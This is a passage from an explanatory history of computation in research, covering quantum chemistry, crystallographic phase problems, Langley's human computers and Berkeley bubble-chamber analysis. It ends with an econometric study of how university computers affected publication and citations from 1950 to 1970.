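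By 1976 the critics had the stronger case about what quantum mechanics had contributed to chemistry so far. Wilson judged that calculation could seldom replace experiment. Copying a bond length from a similar molecule was generally more accurate than calculating it, and vastly simpler. For energies, he still regarded James and Coolidge's work as the landmark. He thought the most important contributions were qualitative ideas, such as the Woodward–Hoffmann rules of 1965. Chemists can apply these rules with a pencil, using the symmetry of orbitals to predict how certain reactions will go. *Revolutions in Chemistry*, a more recent assessment, treats the rules as the tipping point at which quantum theory changed chemistry as a whole.

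Computers eventually made calculation a routine tool, but accurate calculations still take a lot of computing time. With one of the most accurate standard methods, doubling the size of a molecule makes the calculation 128 times as long, according to Physics Today's *chemistry on the computer*. A computer 1,000 times as fast can handle a molecule only about 2.7 times as large. For larger molecules, chemists needed a theory that required less computation. The physicist Walter Kohn showed in the 1960s that the energy depends only on the average density of electrons at each point, which has three variables however many electrons there are. Wilson pointed out in 1976 that this result did not specify how the energy depends on the density. Researchers later found good approximations. *From digital hype to analogue reality* dates the method's arrival in GAUSSIAN, the chemist John Pople's widely used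 program, to the early 1990s, more than thirty years after the 35-minute nitrogen calculation.

### How X-ray spots become a map of atoms

Crystallographers had the more definite goal of finding where the atoms are. A crystal repeats one small box of atoms, the unit cell, in every direction. X-rays passing through the crystal come out as separate beams, each of which makes a spot on a film. Each spot corresponds to a wave that fits a whole number of times across the cell, and the square root of the spot's intensity gives the wave's height. The sum of all the waves, called a Fourier sum, gives the density of electrons, which peaks at the atoms.

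The film does not record the phase of each wave, which is where its crests fall. Without the phases, nobody can add the waves correctly. A cell with one dimension and two identical atoms, at 0.2 and 0.8 of its length, shows how much this matters. The cell is symmetrical, so each wave has either a crest or a trough at the edge, and its phase is simply a plus or a minus sign. The density at position x is

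ρ(x) = F₀ + 2[F₁ cos(2πx) + F₂ cos(4πx) + F₃ cos(6πx) + F₄ cos(8πx)]

if the sum stops after four waves. For point-like atoms of unit strength, F₀ is 2, and the other four values are 0.62, −1.62, −1.62 and 0.62. The film gives only the sizes. The table compares the map made with the right signs and the map that results if someone assumes that they are all positive.

| Position | Density, right signs | Density, all signs positive |
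|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 10.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 (atom) | 8.0 | −2.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The arithmetic is correct in both columns, but the wrong signs put the peak where there is no atom and a hole where there is an atom. Four waves allow only 16 combinations of signs, few enough for a person to try them all. A hundred waves allow about 10³⁰. In a crystal without this symmetry, each phase can be any angle.

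### Adding waves with paper strips

Once a crystallographer had a set of phases, the sum was long but simple. In the 1930s the British crystallographers Arnold Beevers and Henry Lipson made it much shorter by printing strips of card that saved users from looking up cosines and multiplying. Each strip listed the values of one wave of a given height and frequency at regular intervals across the cell. The user took the strip for each spot from a box, laid the strips under one another and added up the columns.

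They also did the sum one direction at a time. Suppose a flat map has 60 by 60 points and uses 225 waves, from 15 frequencies in each direction. Adding every wave at every point takes 225 × 3,600, or 810,000 terms. If the user first adds along one direction for each of the 15 frequencies in the other, that takes 15 × 15 × 60 = 13,500 terms. Combining the results at every point takes another 15 × 3,600 = 54,000. The total is 67,500, a twelfth of the work. (The full method handles sines as well as cosines, but the saving is similar.)

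Punched-card machines suited this work as well as they had suited Comrie's tables of the Moon. After leaving the almanac office, Comrie founded Scientific Computing Service, a company that did calculations for paying customers. In 1949 it did the numerical work for a detailed map of naphthalene, the compound in mothballs. That December, a paper at an IBM computation seminar described an improved punched-card method for the reverse calculation, which predicts the spots that a proposed arrangement of atoms would produce. Crystallographers repeated this calculation many times while correcting a structure.

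### Penicillin, vitamin B12 and myoglobin

Three famous structures show how the calculations grew. The years of work are approximate, and the atoms do not include hydrogen.

| Structure | Atoms | Solved | Years of work | Main means of calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 23 | 1945 | 3 | Strips and punched-card machines |
| Vitamin B12 | 93 | 1956 | 8 | Punched-card machines and the SWAC computer |
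| Myoglobin | about 1,260 | 1957 (outline), 1959 (most atoms) | 10–12 | The EDSAC and EDSAC 2 computers |

Solving a structure took longer as the machines got faster, because crystallographers used them to attempt much larger molecules. The number of atoms rose more than fiftyfold from penicillin to myoglobin, while the years of work rose about fourfold.

Dorothy Hodgkin at Oxford led the work on penicillin and vitamin B12. Chemists disagreed about whether penicillin contained an unusual four-membered ring, and the electron density map showed that it did. Hodgkin's group worked out the phases partly by comparing crystals that contained different metals. The result came too late to affect wartime production, since manufacturers were already making penicillin from mold without knowing its structure.

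Vitamin B12 has a cobalt atom at its center. Cobalt scatters X-rays much more strongly than carbon does, so its position gave rough phases for the first map. The group picked out the atoms it could recognize, used them to calculate better phases, and made another map. Kenneth Trueblood, a chemist in Los Angeles, offered to run the long calculations each round required on SWAC, an electronic computer at UCLA, and the two groups exchanged data and results by mail. As with Eckert's orbits, each calculation depended on the last, so extra staff would not have helped much.

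John Kendrew's group at Cambridge worked on myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle. Its 1957 map used about 400 spots and could distinguish details 6 angstroms apart (an angstrom is a ten-millionth of a millimeter), enough to show how the chain folds but not its atoms. Details three times as fine require three times as many waves in each of three directions, or 27 times as many spots. That would be 10,800, and the group used about 9,600 for its map at 2 angstroms. The finer map, which no one had tried to calculate by hand, also needed about 27 times as many points. Adding every wave at every point would have taken over 700 times as much work, although working one direction at a time cuts this a great deal.

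These maps required a solution to the phase problem for proteins, so faster arithmetic alone would not have produced them earlier. Max Perutz, in the same laboratory, had been studying hemoglobin since 1937. In 1953 he showed that attaching heavy atoms such as mercury to the protein changed the spots enough to reveal their phases, provided that the rest of the crystal stayed the same. Kendrew's group then had to find heavy atoms that would attach to myoglobin in the right way, grow crystals containing them, and measure thousands of spots for each kind of crystal.

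### The steps that remained

Computers first took over the Fourier sums and the repeated corrections, and later much of the measuring. Crystallographers had judged the darkness of spots on film by eye, but in the 1960s they began to use computer-controlled instruments that turned the crystal and counted the X-rays.

Computers also largely solved the phase problem for small molecules. In the early 1950s, Herbert Hauptman and Jerome Karle showed that the phases of strong spots are related, because electron density cannot be negative and must be concentrated in atoms. In the one-dimensional example, a hole where the atom should be is a clue that the signs are wrong. Using these relations on a real crystal means testing many sets of phases, and the method came into wide use only after computers had spread through the universities. Chemists could then solve structures that contained no heavy atom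 to start from.

Computers did not remove the need to grow crystals, however. Small molecules often crystallize readily, and the Cambridge Structural Database, which collects structures of carbon compounds, passed one million entries in 2019. Proteins are much harder to purify and crystallize. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures, twelve years after the detailed map of myoglobin. It had about 500 by 1990, more than 13,000 by 2000 and over 200,000 by 2023.

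Computers had become thousands of times faster during years when the number of known protein structures barely grew. The rise in the 1990s owed much to changes in the laboratory. Biologists learned to make large amounts of a chosen protein in bacteria, froze crystals to reduce X-ray damage, and used far more intense X-ray beams from particle accelerators. These beams also gave them a new way to find the phases. The resulting archive of structures later made it possible to train AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, although knowing a structure is only one step in designing a drug.

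## Laboratory staff at Langley and Berkeley

Unlike the chemists and crystallographers, the aeronautics laboratory at Langley, Virginia, had trained hundreds of human computers, so it is a better place to see what happened to people when machines took over their work. At the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, electronic computers instead helped create a hundred jobs for people who looked at photographs.

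### Turning wind-tunnel readings into results

Langley was the main research center of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became part of the new space agency NASA in 1958. In the 1930s and 1940s its engineers improved wings and propellers mostly by trial and error. They built a scale model, measured how it performed in a wind tunnel, changed one feature slightly and tested it again. As Smithsonian magazine's *"Hidden Figures" and Human Computers* (2018) explains, this took an enormous amount of calculation, because somebody had to convert each test's readings into usable results.

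Many of the readings came from manometers, liquid-filled tubes connected to points on the model. The liquid rose or fell with the pressure, and a camera photographed the whole board of tubes. A human computer then read the heights from the film, often with a magnifying glass.

If the pressure at one point on top of a wing is 20 millimeters of mercury below that of the undisturbed air, the difference is about 2,670 pascals. To compare tests at different speeds, engineers divide this difference by ½ρV², where ρ is the air's density and V is its speed. For air with a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter moving at 100 meters per second, ½ρV² is 6,000 pascals, so the pressure coefficient is −0.44. The human computer did this calculation for every tube and plotted the results. If the coefficients averaged −0.4 on top of the wing and 0.1 underneath, the difference of 0.5 measured the force pushing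 the wing upward.

Each step was easy, but there were a great many of them. According to a photograph caption on the website Cosmos Observatory, a board of 100 tubes at NACA's Lewis laboratory in Cleveland often produced only one data point, and a test run could have scores of data points. At 100 readings per point, a run with 60 points would take 6,000 readings.

### From engineers to human computers

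Langley's engineers originally did these calculations themselves. In 1935 the laboratory hired five women to take over the work. Some people at NACA objected to the price of the calculating machines the women would need, according to Physics Today's *What it took to be a NASA computer* (2017).

The group grew quickly during the war. McLennan and Gainer (2012), in *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*, count 75 human computers in 1942 and say the department had trained about 400 women by 1946. The second figure is a cumulative total, so the number working at any one time was probably lower. Some worked in a central pool and others in sections at individual wind tunnels. Langley's total staff rose from 940 to 3,220 between 1941 and 1945.

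The best contemporary evidence of how well the arrangement worked is a memorandum by R. H. Cramer dated April 27, 1942. Cramer reported that the engineers admitted the women "do their work more rapidly and accurately than they would". The engineers also felt that repetitive calculation wasted their own experience. McLennan and Gainer, citing the same memorandum, add that the human computers did more in a morning than an engineer could finish alone in a day.

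Cramer represented the Curtiss aircraft company at Langley, although Physics Today calls this an internal memo. He wrote it to a Curtiss personnel manager about how the company might set up a similar group. As an outsider, he had less reason to flatter the laboratory, but he was passing on the engineers' opinions, and a timed comparison would be stronger evidence.

A junior computer earned $1,440 a year, while a junior engineer, often a man with similar qualifications, started at $2,600. If one woman really did an engineer's day of calculation in half a day, the same work would have cost about 28 percent as much in wages. That saving would have come partly from practice and good organization and partly from paying women less.

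Langley therefore made its first improvement by giving the arithmetic to other people, as de Prony had done. The women used slide rules and desk calculators, and they needed judgment as well as speed. Paul Ceruzzi, a historian whose study of the memo was summarized in Smithsonian magazine, points out that they had to smooth irregular data, fill in missing values and organize long calculations without making mistakes. Some wrote handbooks on these methods, and a number coauthored research reports.

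### The West Area group

In 1941 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to hire without regard to race. NACA was short of human computers and began to recruit Black women with college degrees. Langley put them in a separate section, the West Area Computers, and required them to use separate bathrooms and cafeteria tables. It also required every Black recruit to take a chemistry course before starting work. Miriam Mann, who started in 1943, had to take the course even though she already had a chemistry degree.

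The job nevertheless paid much better than the alternatives. Langley offered Dorothy Vaughan, one of the first in the group, $2,000 a year, more than twice her salary as a mathematics teacher. It also let women stay after they married or had children, which was unusual at the time.

The West Area group did the same work as the white women and lent staff to other sections. Some of these assignments became permanent. Katherine Johnson joined in 1953, went to the Flight Research Division on a temporary assignment within weeks, and never returned to the pool. She later calculated trajectories for the first American astronauts, and in 1967 she coauthored a report on how a crew could navigate between the Earth and the Moon if automatic guidance failed.

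### The machines arrive

Langley acquired its first large programmable calculator from Bell Laboratories in 1947. It used 9,000 relays, which are electromechanical switches, according to *A Brief History of Electrical Technology*, although McLennan and Gainer call it electronic. A group of human computers under Sara Bullock programmed the machine to solve equations for flight near the speed of sound.

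Machines took over the work in stages. According to NASA, film readers replaced hand transcription of manometer heights at Lewis in the early 1950s. They could make 50 measurements a minute, or 6,000 in two hours. The readings went onto punched cards, and the women who had once written them down now operated the equipment. When Lewis opened a new supersonic tunnel in 1956, a UNIVAC computer processed most of the digital data and returned the results to the control room in several minutes. Around 1957, 65 to 70 women still worked as human computers at another Lewis tunnel.

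A photograph dated March 21, 1957, which Space.com published as *Space History Photo*, shows a man and a woman using an IBM 704 for aeronautical research. At NASA's Ames laboratory in California, theoretical problems such as heat transfer and orbits took up 95 percent of the 704's working time, and wind-tunnel data and a little bookkeeping took up the rest. Other machines may have processed more of the tunnel data, but much of the 704's work probably added to the existing calculations rather than replacing them.

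Human and electronic computing overlapped for at least twenty years. In 1967 Langley still had a pool of human computers, who by then also wrote programs, according to NASA's *Standing on the Shoulders of a Computer*. Smithsonian Magazine says that teams of human computers remained common until the 1980s, when there were enough electronic machines to meet demand. That seems late for a laboratory as well equipped as Langley, where McLennan and Gainer trace human computers only into the 1970s.

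### Where Langley's staff went

A popular version of the story, which Space.com's *NASA's real 'Hidden Figures'* repeats, is that the West Area women became engineers and programmers. Some did. But the laboratory's own order closing the group gives a less tidy picture. In the *Memo from NACA Associate Director Floyd L. Thompson*, dated May 5, 1958, Thompson assigned the ten remaining women to new units:

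| New unit | Number of women |
|---|---|
| Gas dynamics | 2 |
| Supersonic tunnels | 2 |
| 20-inch hypersonic jet | 2 |
| Aerodynamics | 1 |
| 11-inch hypersonic tunnel | 1 |
| Ground loads | 1 |
| Analytical computing | 1 |

Vaughan went to analytical computing. The other nine joined research units, several at wind tunnels. Thompson did not list their new job titles, so some may have continued to do hand calculations. He also gave no reason for closing the group, so his order is poor evidence that a machine had replaced it. All ten kept jobs at the laboratory, but the order does not cover anyone who had left earlier.

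Vera Huckel and Helen Willey, two of NACA's earliest human computers, stayed with it and later NASA for decades. Margaret Hurt worked at one wind tunnel for 30 years. Christine Darden joined the computing pool in 1967 with a master's degree in applied mathematics and asked why men with the same education were starting as engineers. She moved to sonic boom research after five years, according to McLennan and Gainer, or eight, according to NASA, and later earned a doctorate in engineering.

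No one seems to have counted how many of the roughly 400 women became programmers, became engineers or left. Accounts of their careers come largely from interviews and from women who stayed long enough to become prominent, so they probably make the transition look easier than it was. Accounts of ENIAC have the same problem. Light, in *When Computers Were Women*, writes of nearly 200 human computers on that project, but the six who became its first programmers are much better known.

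### Did aircraft research speed up?

McLennan and Gainer credit the human computers with helping Langley keep up with the demands of the war and the early space race. This is plausible because engineers used the results of one test to plan the next, so late calculations could hold up all the work that followed. But they do not compare the number of tests or aircraft designs before and after either change, so the effect on the pace of research remains unknown.

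Faster calculation could shorten only part of the cycle. If building a model took four weeks, testing it one week and analyzing the data another, instant calculation would cut the total from six weeks to five. Getting results in minutes could also let an engineer who saw an odd one repeat or change the run while the model was still in the tunnel. Some laboratories recorded readings on paper tape that went straight into a computer, which sped up testing. The engineers still needed the tunnel, the model and eventually a test flight.

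### How physicists read bubble-chamber film

At Berkeley, physicists used a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid kept close to boiling, to study particles produced by an accelerator called the Bevatron. A sudden drop in pressure made the liquid ready to boil, and bubbles formed first along the path of any electrically charged particle. Cameras photographed the bubbles from two angles so that the tracks could be reconstructed in three dimensions.

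A magnet bends the tracks, and the curvature gives each particle's momentum. For a particle with the charge of one electron, the momentum in billions of electron volts (divided by the speed of light) is 0.3 times the magnetic field in tesla times the radius of the curve in meters. In a field of 1.5 tesla, a radius of 2 meters means a momentum of 0.9. The measurements had to be precise because the middle of a half-meter length of this track is only 16 millimeters from a straight line between its ends, so an error of one millimeter changes the calculated momentum by about 6 percent.

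The physicist Luis Alvarez led the group that built the largest of these chambers. *The Hydrogen Bubble Chamber and the Strange Resonances* (Alvarez 1985), his talk at a conference on the history of particle physics, describes how physicists had earlier analyzed photographs from cloud chambers, which used gas instead of liquid. A physicist projected both views onto a tilting table, moved the table until the two images of a track coincided, and read off the angles. The physicist found the curvature by comparing the track with a set of printed circles. One person might solve two events a day, where an event was a collision or decay and the tracks around it.

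That was fast enough for a gas, in which few particles collide. Liquid is so much denser that Alvarez expected about a thousand times as many events. In 1955 he asked the Atomic Energy Commission for money to build a chamber 72 inches long. He warned that in one day it would produce enough interesting events to occupy all the world's cloud-chamber experts for a year. Without a faster way to analyze the film, he wrote, it would be just "a very expensive toy". His proposal therefore included measuring machines and electronic computers. The commission approved $2.5 million, and the chamber began operating in March 1959.

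### More film, more people

At first the physicists searched the film themselves. In 1956 they used a 10-inch chamber to look for short-lived particles called K mesons that had come to rest in liquid hydrogen. Their beam was so poor that they found about one per roll of 400 pairs of photographs. They eventually found 137, which implies that they looked through roughly 55,000 pairs.

The poor beam let in many other particles, which led to an unexpected discovery. The physicists noticed negative muons with more energy than usual. The new track often began after a gap of several millimeters, which they had previously dismissed as a coincidence. They first suspected an unknown particle, but with help from an astrophysicist they worked out that a muon was pulling a proton and a deuteron (a heavy hydrogen nucleus) so close together that they fused. A scanner told to record only certain patterns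 might have skipped these tracks.

As film accumulated, the group trained scanners to find and record the interesting events, and measuring became a separate job. The first measuring machine, nicknamed the Franckenstein after its designer, Jack Franck, worked reliably from 1957. An operator selected a track, and the machine followed it automatically and recorded its coordinates for a computer. Its successors were faster, and the fastest was the Spiral Reader, which came into use in the 1960s after two failed attempts. A small computer controlled it, replacing the fixed circuits that had made an earlier version unreliable.

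The group's annual output rose roughly exponentially from 1957 to 1966 and reached a rate of about 1.5 million events a year in 1968. Two Spiral Readers had measured 1.25 million events in the previous twelve months. Alvarez said in 1985 that each could measure almost a million a year. This was presumably its capacity, since the two machines had averaged less than that over those twelve months.

The scanning and measuring department eventually employed about 100 people, most of them undergraduates working part-time. There is no yearly count of the staff, but the group had no professional scanners at all when it began searching the 1956 film. Measuring 1.5 million events by the old method, at two a day for 250 days a year, would have taken 3,000 people. The machines therefore reduced the labor per event at least thirtyfold, and the laboratory still hired people because it wanted to measure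 so many more events. (The comparison is generous to the machines, since it leaves out the engineers and programmers who built the system.)

The chamber contributed to this growth as much as the computers did. It could take about a million photographs a year, according to the *Award ceremony speech* for Alvarez's 1968 Nobel Prize in Physics. But Alvarez had argued that the chamber was worth building only if machines could help analyze its film, so the scanners' jobs depended on both.

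### Which tasks the computers took over

A measured event still needed a lot of calculation. Energy and momentum are the same before and after a collision, but because of measurement errors, the measured values don't balance exactly. Physicists used to plot the directions of the tracks on a map of a sphere and shift the points slightly, within the likely errors, until the momenta balanced. Then they adjusted the momenta and started again. An experienced physicist could solve only a few of these problems a day.

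Between 1957 and 1959, Frank Solmitz, Arthur Rosenfeld and two colleagues from other universities wrote programs to do this automatically. While they worked, printouts from the first measurements lay unanalyzed, which slowed the group's research in the short run. A respected visitor told Alvarez that the programmers should go back to solving the problems by hand, because they could answer some important questions in a month or two. Alvarez disagreed because he expected the group to do more physics over the following years if they finished the programs.

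By the late 1960s the work was divided quite differently:

| Task | Mid-1950s | Late 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Finding events on film | Physicists | Trained scanners |
| Measuring tracks | People, from projected images | People with automatic measuring machines |
| Reconstructing tracks in space | People | Computers |
| Balancing energy and momentum | Physicists | Computers |
| Choosing between particle identities that both fit | Physicists | Physicists |
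| Plotting the results | Physicists | Computers |
| Judging whether a pattern is real | Physicists | Physicists, with simulated data |

Computers took over three of these seven tasks completely, but dividing the work more finely would change that fraction. This matters for models such as the one in Benjamin Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, where the share of tasks that machines perform helps determine how much research speeds up.

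Plotting is an example of how the physicist's job changed. A program could print hundreds of graphs in a document three inches thick, so nobody had to decide in advance which ones were worth drawing. The physicist leafed through them, looking for interesting features.

People were not always good at judging graphs. Alvarez had long suspected that many published "bumps" were only chance fluctuations. At his suggestion, a colleague wrote a program that generated a hundred random graphs from a smooth curve, and physicists tried to pick the real experimental result from among them. The first experimenter to try it had been confident about his own bump, but he dismissed his own graph and chose two of the random ones as significant.

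### Particles that left no track

The large number of measured events, together with the programs, led to discoveries that nobody had planned. Some particles last only about 10⁻²² seconds, far too short a time to leave a visible track, but physicists can calculate their mass from the particles they decay into:

M² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

Here E₁ and E₂ are the energies of the two decay products and p₁ and p₂ are their momenta, in units where the speed of light is 1. Suppose a lambda particle, with a mass of 1,116 million electron volts, and a pion, with a mass of 140, fly apart in opposite directions, each with a momentum of 208. Their momenta cancel, so the original mass is the sum of their energies. These are √(1,116² + 208²) = 1,135 and √(140² + 208²) = 251, which gives a mass of about 1,386. One event is weak evidence, because unrelated particles can give the same value by chance.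 If many events cluster near one mass, the bump suggests that a short-lived particle existed.

Two graduate students, Stan Wojcicki and Bill Graziano, found such a bump by accident in film from a 15-inch chamber. It revealed a particle with a mass of about 1,385 MeV, the first of three new particles the group discovered in this way. Other laboratories soon found more, some in film that Berkeley had shared. Alvarez had designed the chambers to show tracks between a few millimeters and about 20 centimeters long, but these particles traveled only about a trillionth as far. He credited both the software and the students' persistence for finding them.

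Some discoveries, however, required a more powerful accelerator. Theorists had noticed that related particles came at masses of about 1,232, 1,385 and 1,530, roughly 150 apart, and predicted another, the omega-minus, at about 1,680. The Berkeley measurements helped to establish this pattern. But the Bevatron did not have enough energy to make the particle, so Alvarez's group could not have found it by analyzing film faster. Physicists at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York, whose accelerator was more powerful, discovered it a few years later with an 80-inch chamber.

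## American universities, 1950–1970

Histories of computing tend to cover projects in which a computer led to something important, so the cases so far may not be typical. Aldighieri and Malpassi, economists at Northwestern University, avoid this problem by studying all the papers they could link to 184 American universities. Their 2026 working paper compares universities that already had an electronic computer with those that did not yet have one. This comparison is the most direct statistical evidence on whether computers raised the output and influence of subjects that depended on calculation. Their May 2026 slides give the same main results as the paper.

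### How universities got their computers

Universities acquired computers at very different times, mostly because of the cost. A UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million in 2025 dollars. New York University got one in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission. The University of Chicago got the same model in May 1958, when the manufacturer donated it. Before 1955, 12 of the 16 universities with a computer had built their own. The IBM 650 then became the first computer at 49 of the 184 universities, and by 1969 all 184 had at least one computer.

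Researchers mostly depended on their own university's computer. In a 1965 grant proposal, Oregon State University complained that it could exchange data with a computer in Los Angeles for at most an hour and a half a day. Several faculty members had spent considerable time and money traveling there to fix their programs. Some researchers managed to share a computer, as Hodgkin and Trueblood did by mail in their work on vitamin B12. Sharing would make the measured effect of having a computer too small, because some universities without one would have benefited from computers elsewhere.

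Nobody had a complete list of who owned which computer, so Aldighieri and Malpassi built one of 2,200 installations from 82 surveys of the period. They found direct evidence of the installation date for 74 percent of them. For the rest, they used the year the machine first appeared in a survey, which may be later than the year it was installed. As a check, they searched papers for the names of specific machines, such as the University of Illinois's ILLIAC I, and found that researchers began to mention them at about the time they arrived.

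The papers come from OpenAlex, a free database of research publications. About 650,000 papers from 1940 to 1970 have an author at one of the universities, and Aldighieri and Malpassi could search the full text of 73 percent of them. They counted a paper as a computer paper if it contained a term such as "digital computer" or "Fortran". The word "computer" alone could still mean a person, so they ran the analysis both with and without it. The search results closely matched their own classification, by hand, of 200 papers.

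### Numerical intensity

To find out which subjects needed calculation most, they searched papers from 1940–1944, before any university had an electronic computer. A subject's numerical intensity is the share of its papers from those years that contain terms from a list. They avoided later papers because a subject that boomed in the 1960s for some other reason, such as new funding, might have both published more and used computers more, which would make the boom look like an effect of computers.

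The list includes "slide rule", "computed by hand" and several brands of desk calculator, but also general mathematical terms such as "differential equation", "eigenvalue" and "sample size". A mathematician can write a paper about differential equations without calculating any numbers. The measure therefore partly reflects how mathematical a subject was, rather than how much arithmetic its researchers did or paid others to do.

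It still predicts fairly well which fields took up computers. It accounts for 72 percent of the variation in the share of papers that mentioned computers in 1960–1964 across 26 broad fields, and 36 percent across 252 narrower subfields. It predicts best in the physical and social sciences and weakly in the life and health sciences.

### How the comparison works

Suppose university A installs a computer in 1955, and university B still has none in 1965. The following numbers of papers are invented.

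| | Calculation-heavy subjects | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| University A, 1954 | 100 | 100 |
| University A, 1965 | 169 | 140 |
| University B, 1954 | 100 | 100 |
| University B, 1965 | 126 | 120 |

Universities A and B started at the same level of publication. By 1965, A published 34 percent more than B in calculation-heavy subjects (169 against 126). But A may have grown faster overall, since it also published 17 percent more than B in other subjects (140 against 120). Dividing 1.34 by 1.17 removes this general growth and leaves A 15 percent ahead in calculation-heavy subjects.

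Economists call this a triple difference, because it compares before with after, one university with another, and one group of subjects with another. A budget increase across the whole of university A does not affect the result, nor does a national increase in physics funding that reaches both universities equally. The method assumes that without the computer, the gap between the two groups of subjects would have changed by the same amount at both universities. If A hired more physicists than B for reasons unrelated to its computer, the result would wrongly attribute the effect of those hires to the computer.

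Aldighieri and Malpassi average many such comparisons. They split the subfields at the median numerical intensity within each of four domains: physical, social, life and health sciences. So they compare crystallography with other physical sciences rather than with history or medicine.

### Results after ten years

Computer papers began to appear as soon as a university had a machine. By the tenth year, the average university published about 25 more of them a year than it otherwise would have, out of roughly 228 searchable papers. The triple difference gives these gains for calculation-heavy subjects relative to the others after ten years:

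| | Physical sciences | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 15% | 10% |
| Citations per paper | 22% | 32% |

The number of papers among the most-cited 1 percent of their subfield rose much less, by about 2 percent in the calculation-heavy physical sciences relative to the others.

The life and health sciences showed no clear effect. Aldighieri and Malpassi expected this, because numerical intensity predicts computer use poorly in those fields. In the life sciences, some trends had also begun to diverge before the computers arrived, which makes that comparison unreliable.

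The triple difference cannot show whether calculation-heavy subjects grew or the others shrank, so Aldighieri and Malpassi also estimated the effect on each subfield separately, comparing universities that had a computer with those still waiting for one. The next table gives the results for physical and social science subfields near the top and bottom in numerical intensity. The last column shows the top subfield's gain relative to the bottom one's.

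| | 90th percentile | 10th percentile | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 31% | 17% | 12% |
| Citations per paper | 51% | 24% | 22% |

Both kinds of subject grew, which suggests that universities did not simply move researchers from one to the other. The relative gains are also close to those from the triple difference. But more people were writing papers in the calculation-heavy subjects, so the results do not show that each researcher published more. In the physical sciences, the gap in the number of authors between these subjects and the others grew by about 1.5 after installation.

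### Evidence for latent demand

By 1971 the median university in the sample had installed eight computers. In the late 1940s Howard Aiken, who designed early computers at Harvard, had predicted that there would never be enough problems for more than one or two such machines. Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that researchers had been short of tools rather than ideas.

One reason to think so is that the gains came quickly. Economists usually expect a technology with many uses, such as electricity, to take decades to raise productivity, because people have to reorganize their work around it. At the universities, effects appeared within years and were largest where researchers had calculated most before 1945. Citations per paper rose along with the number of papers. If computers had only made it easier to produce routine papers, the average paper should have received fewer citations.

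Researchers also already had uses for computers. Aldighieri and Malpassi used language models to classify the uses of computers in about 31,000 papers from 1950–1970. Numerical calculation and mathematical modeling made up 22 percent of the uses, simulation 21 percent and statistical analysis 19 percent. Simulation was common from the beginning, although few researchers could have attempted it by hand.

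Statistics mattered most outside the physical sciences. Psychologists, for example, used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits behind many test scores. The first step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. With 30 tests there are 435 pairs, and for 200 people each pair takes 200 multiplications, or 87,000 in all. At five to ten seconds per multiplication on a desk calculator, this step alone would take about 120 to 240 hours. A psychologist could spend that much time on one set of tests, but not on every new set.

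Aldighieri and Malpassi also looked for signs that computers had revived old ideas. They used a measure of "sleeping beauties", papers that hardly anyone cites for years and many people cite later. Suppose a paper has no citations for ten years and then gets ten in a single year. A straight line from zero to that peak would have passed through one citation after a year, two after two years, and so on. The paper's score is the total shortfall below the line, which is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. A paper whose citations had risen steadily along the line would score zero. (The full formula also divides each year's shortfall by that year's citations, if there were any.)

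Works cited in computer papers scored about 20 percent higher, on average, than works cited in other papers. This is consistent with researchers returning to problems that had needed a computer. But the measure does not show why the earlier work had been neglected, and papers can be neglected for reasons unrelated to how hard the calculations were.

Aldighieri and Malpassi also found that the oldest work cited in a computer paper was 1.3 years older than in other papers, and the newest was slightly newer. They interpret this as new research drawing on old ideas. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because computer papers also cited about two more works each, on an average of five and a half. In a longer list, the oldest work will usually be older and the newest one newer, even if the researcher picks works in the same way. The 20 percent difference in average scores does not have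 this problem.

### More simulation and methods

After a university installed a computer, a larger share of its papers presented methods or simulations, and a smaller share reported observations and experiments. The number of empirical papers still increased, but more slowly than the number of other papers. The share of theoretical papers may also have risen, though the estimate is imprecise. Aldighieri and Malpassi used a language model to classify 177,243 papers, then trained a simpler program on the results to classify the rest.

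Simulation remained rare, accounting for about 1 percent of the classified papers from 1951–1969, compared with 11 percent for methods and 48 percent for empirical work. In the empirical papers examined, researchers mostly used computers to process measurements. One group recorded children's heart sounds on tape and used a computer to screen the recordings for disease.

Some of the change fits latent demand well. Titles of theoretical papers mentioned plasma more often after installation, and physicists had long known the equations for plasmas but had been unable to solve them. Latent demand does not explain the papers about computing itself. One methods paper covers the design of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, and one simulation paper models how several users share a computer. Researchers had not been waiting since the 1930s to do this work.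 It was part of computer science, a new subject that arose from the machines and accounts for part of the shift.

Later researchers cited computer papers more often as the origin of a method or concept, and less often as evidence for a fact. This difference explains only about a tenth of the extra citations computer papers received.

### Are the effects too large?

The gains in citations seem too large to have come from computer papers alone. These papers received about 20 percent more citations than other papers, after adjusting for author, year, university and topic, and by the tenth year they made up roughly a tenth of output. At that share, they would raise average citations by only about 2 percent, but the estimated gains for single subfields range from about 24 to 51 percent.

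Calculation-heavy subjects had more than their share of computer papers, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. Even if every paper in a subject had used a computer, an advantage of this size would have raised average citations by about 20 percent, or 29 percent counting only the first five years. Both figures are below the 32 percent relative gain in the social sciences.

The rest may have come from computer use that the keyword search missed, from computer users helping their colleagues, or from better researchers joining universities with computers. But some of it was probably growth that would have happened anyway. Subfields near the 10th percentile, which had relied little on calculation, still had 24 percent more citations per paper.

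Funding could have caused such growth, since a university expanding its science departments might have bought a computer at the same time. Aldighieri and Malpassi point out that the money often came from manufacturers' donations or grants specifically for equipment, rather than from general research budgets. This reduces the problem, but a university could still have won both an equipment grant and other grants. The triple difference is safer because it removes growth that all subjects at a university shared, though it cannot remove the effect of extra money that went mainly to physics and engineering at the universities with computers.

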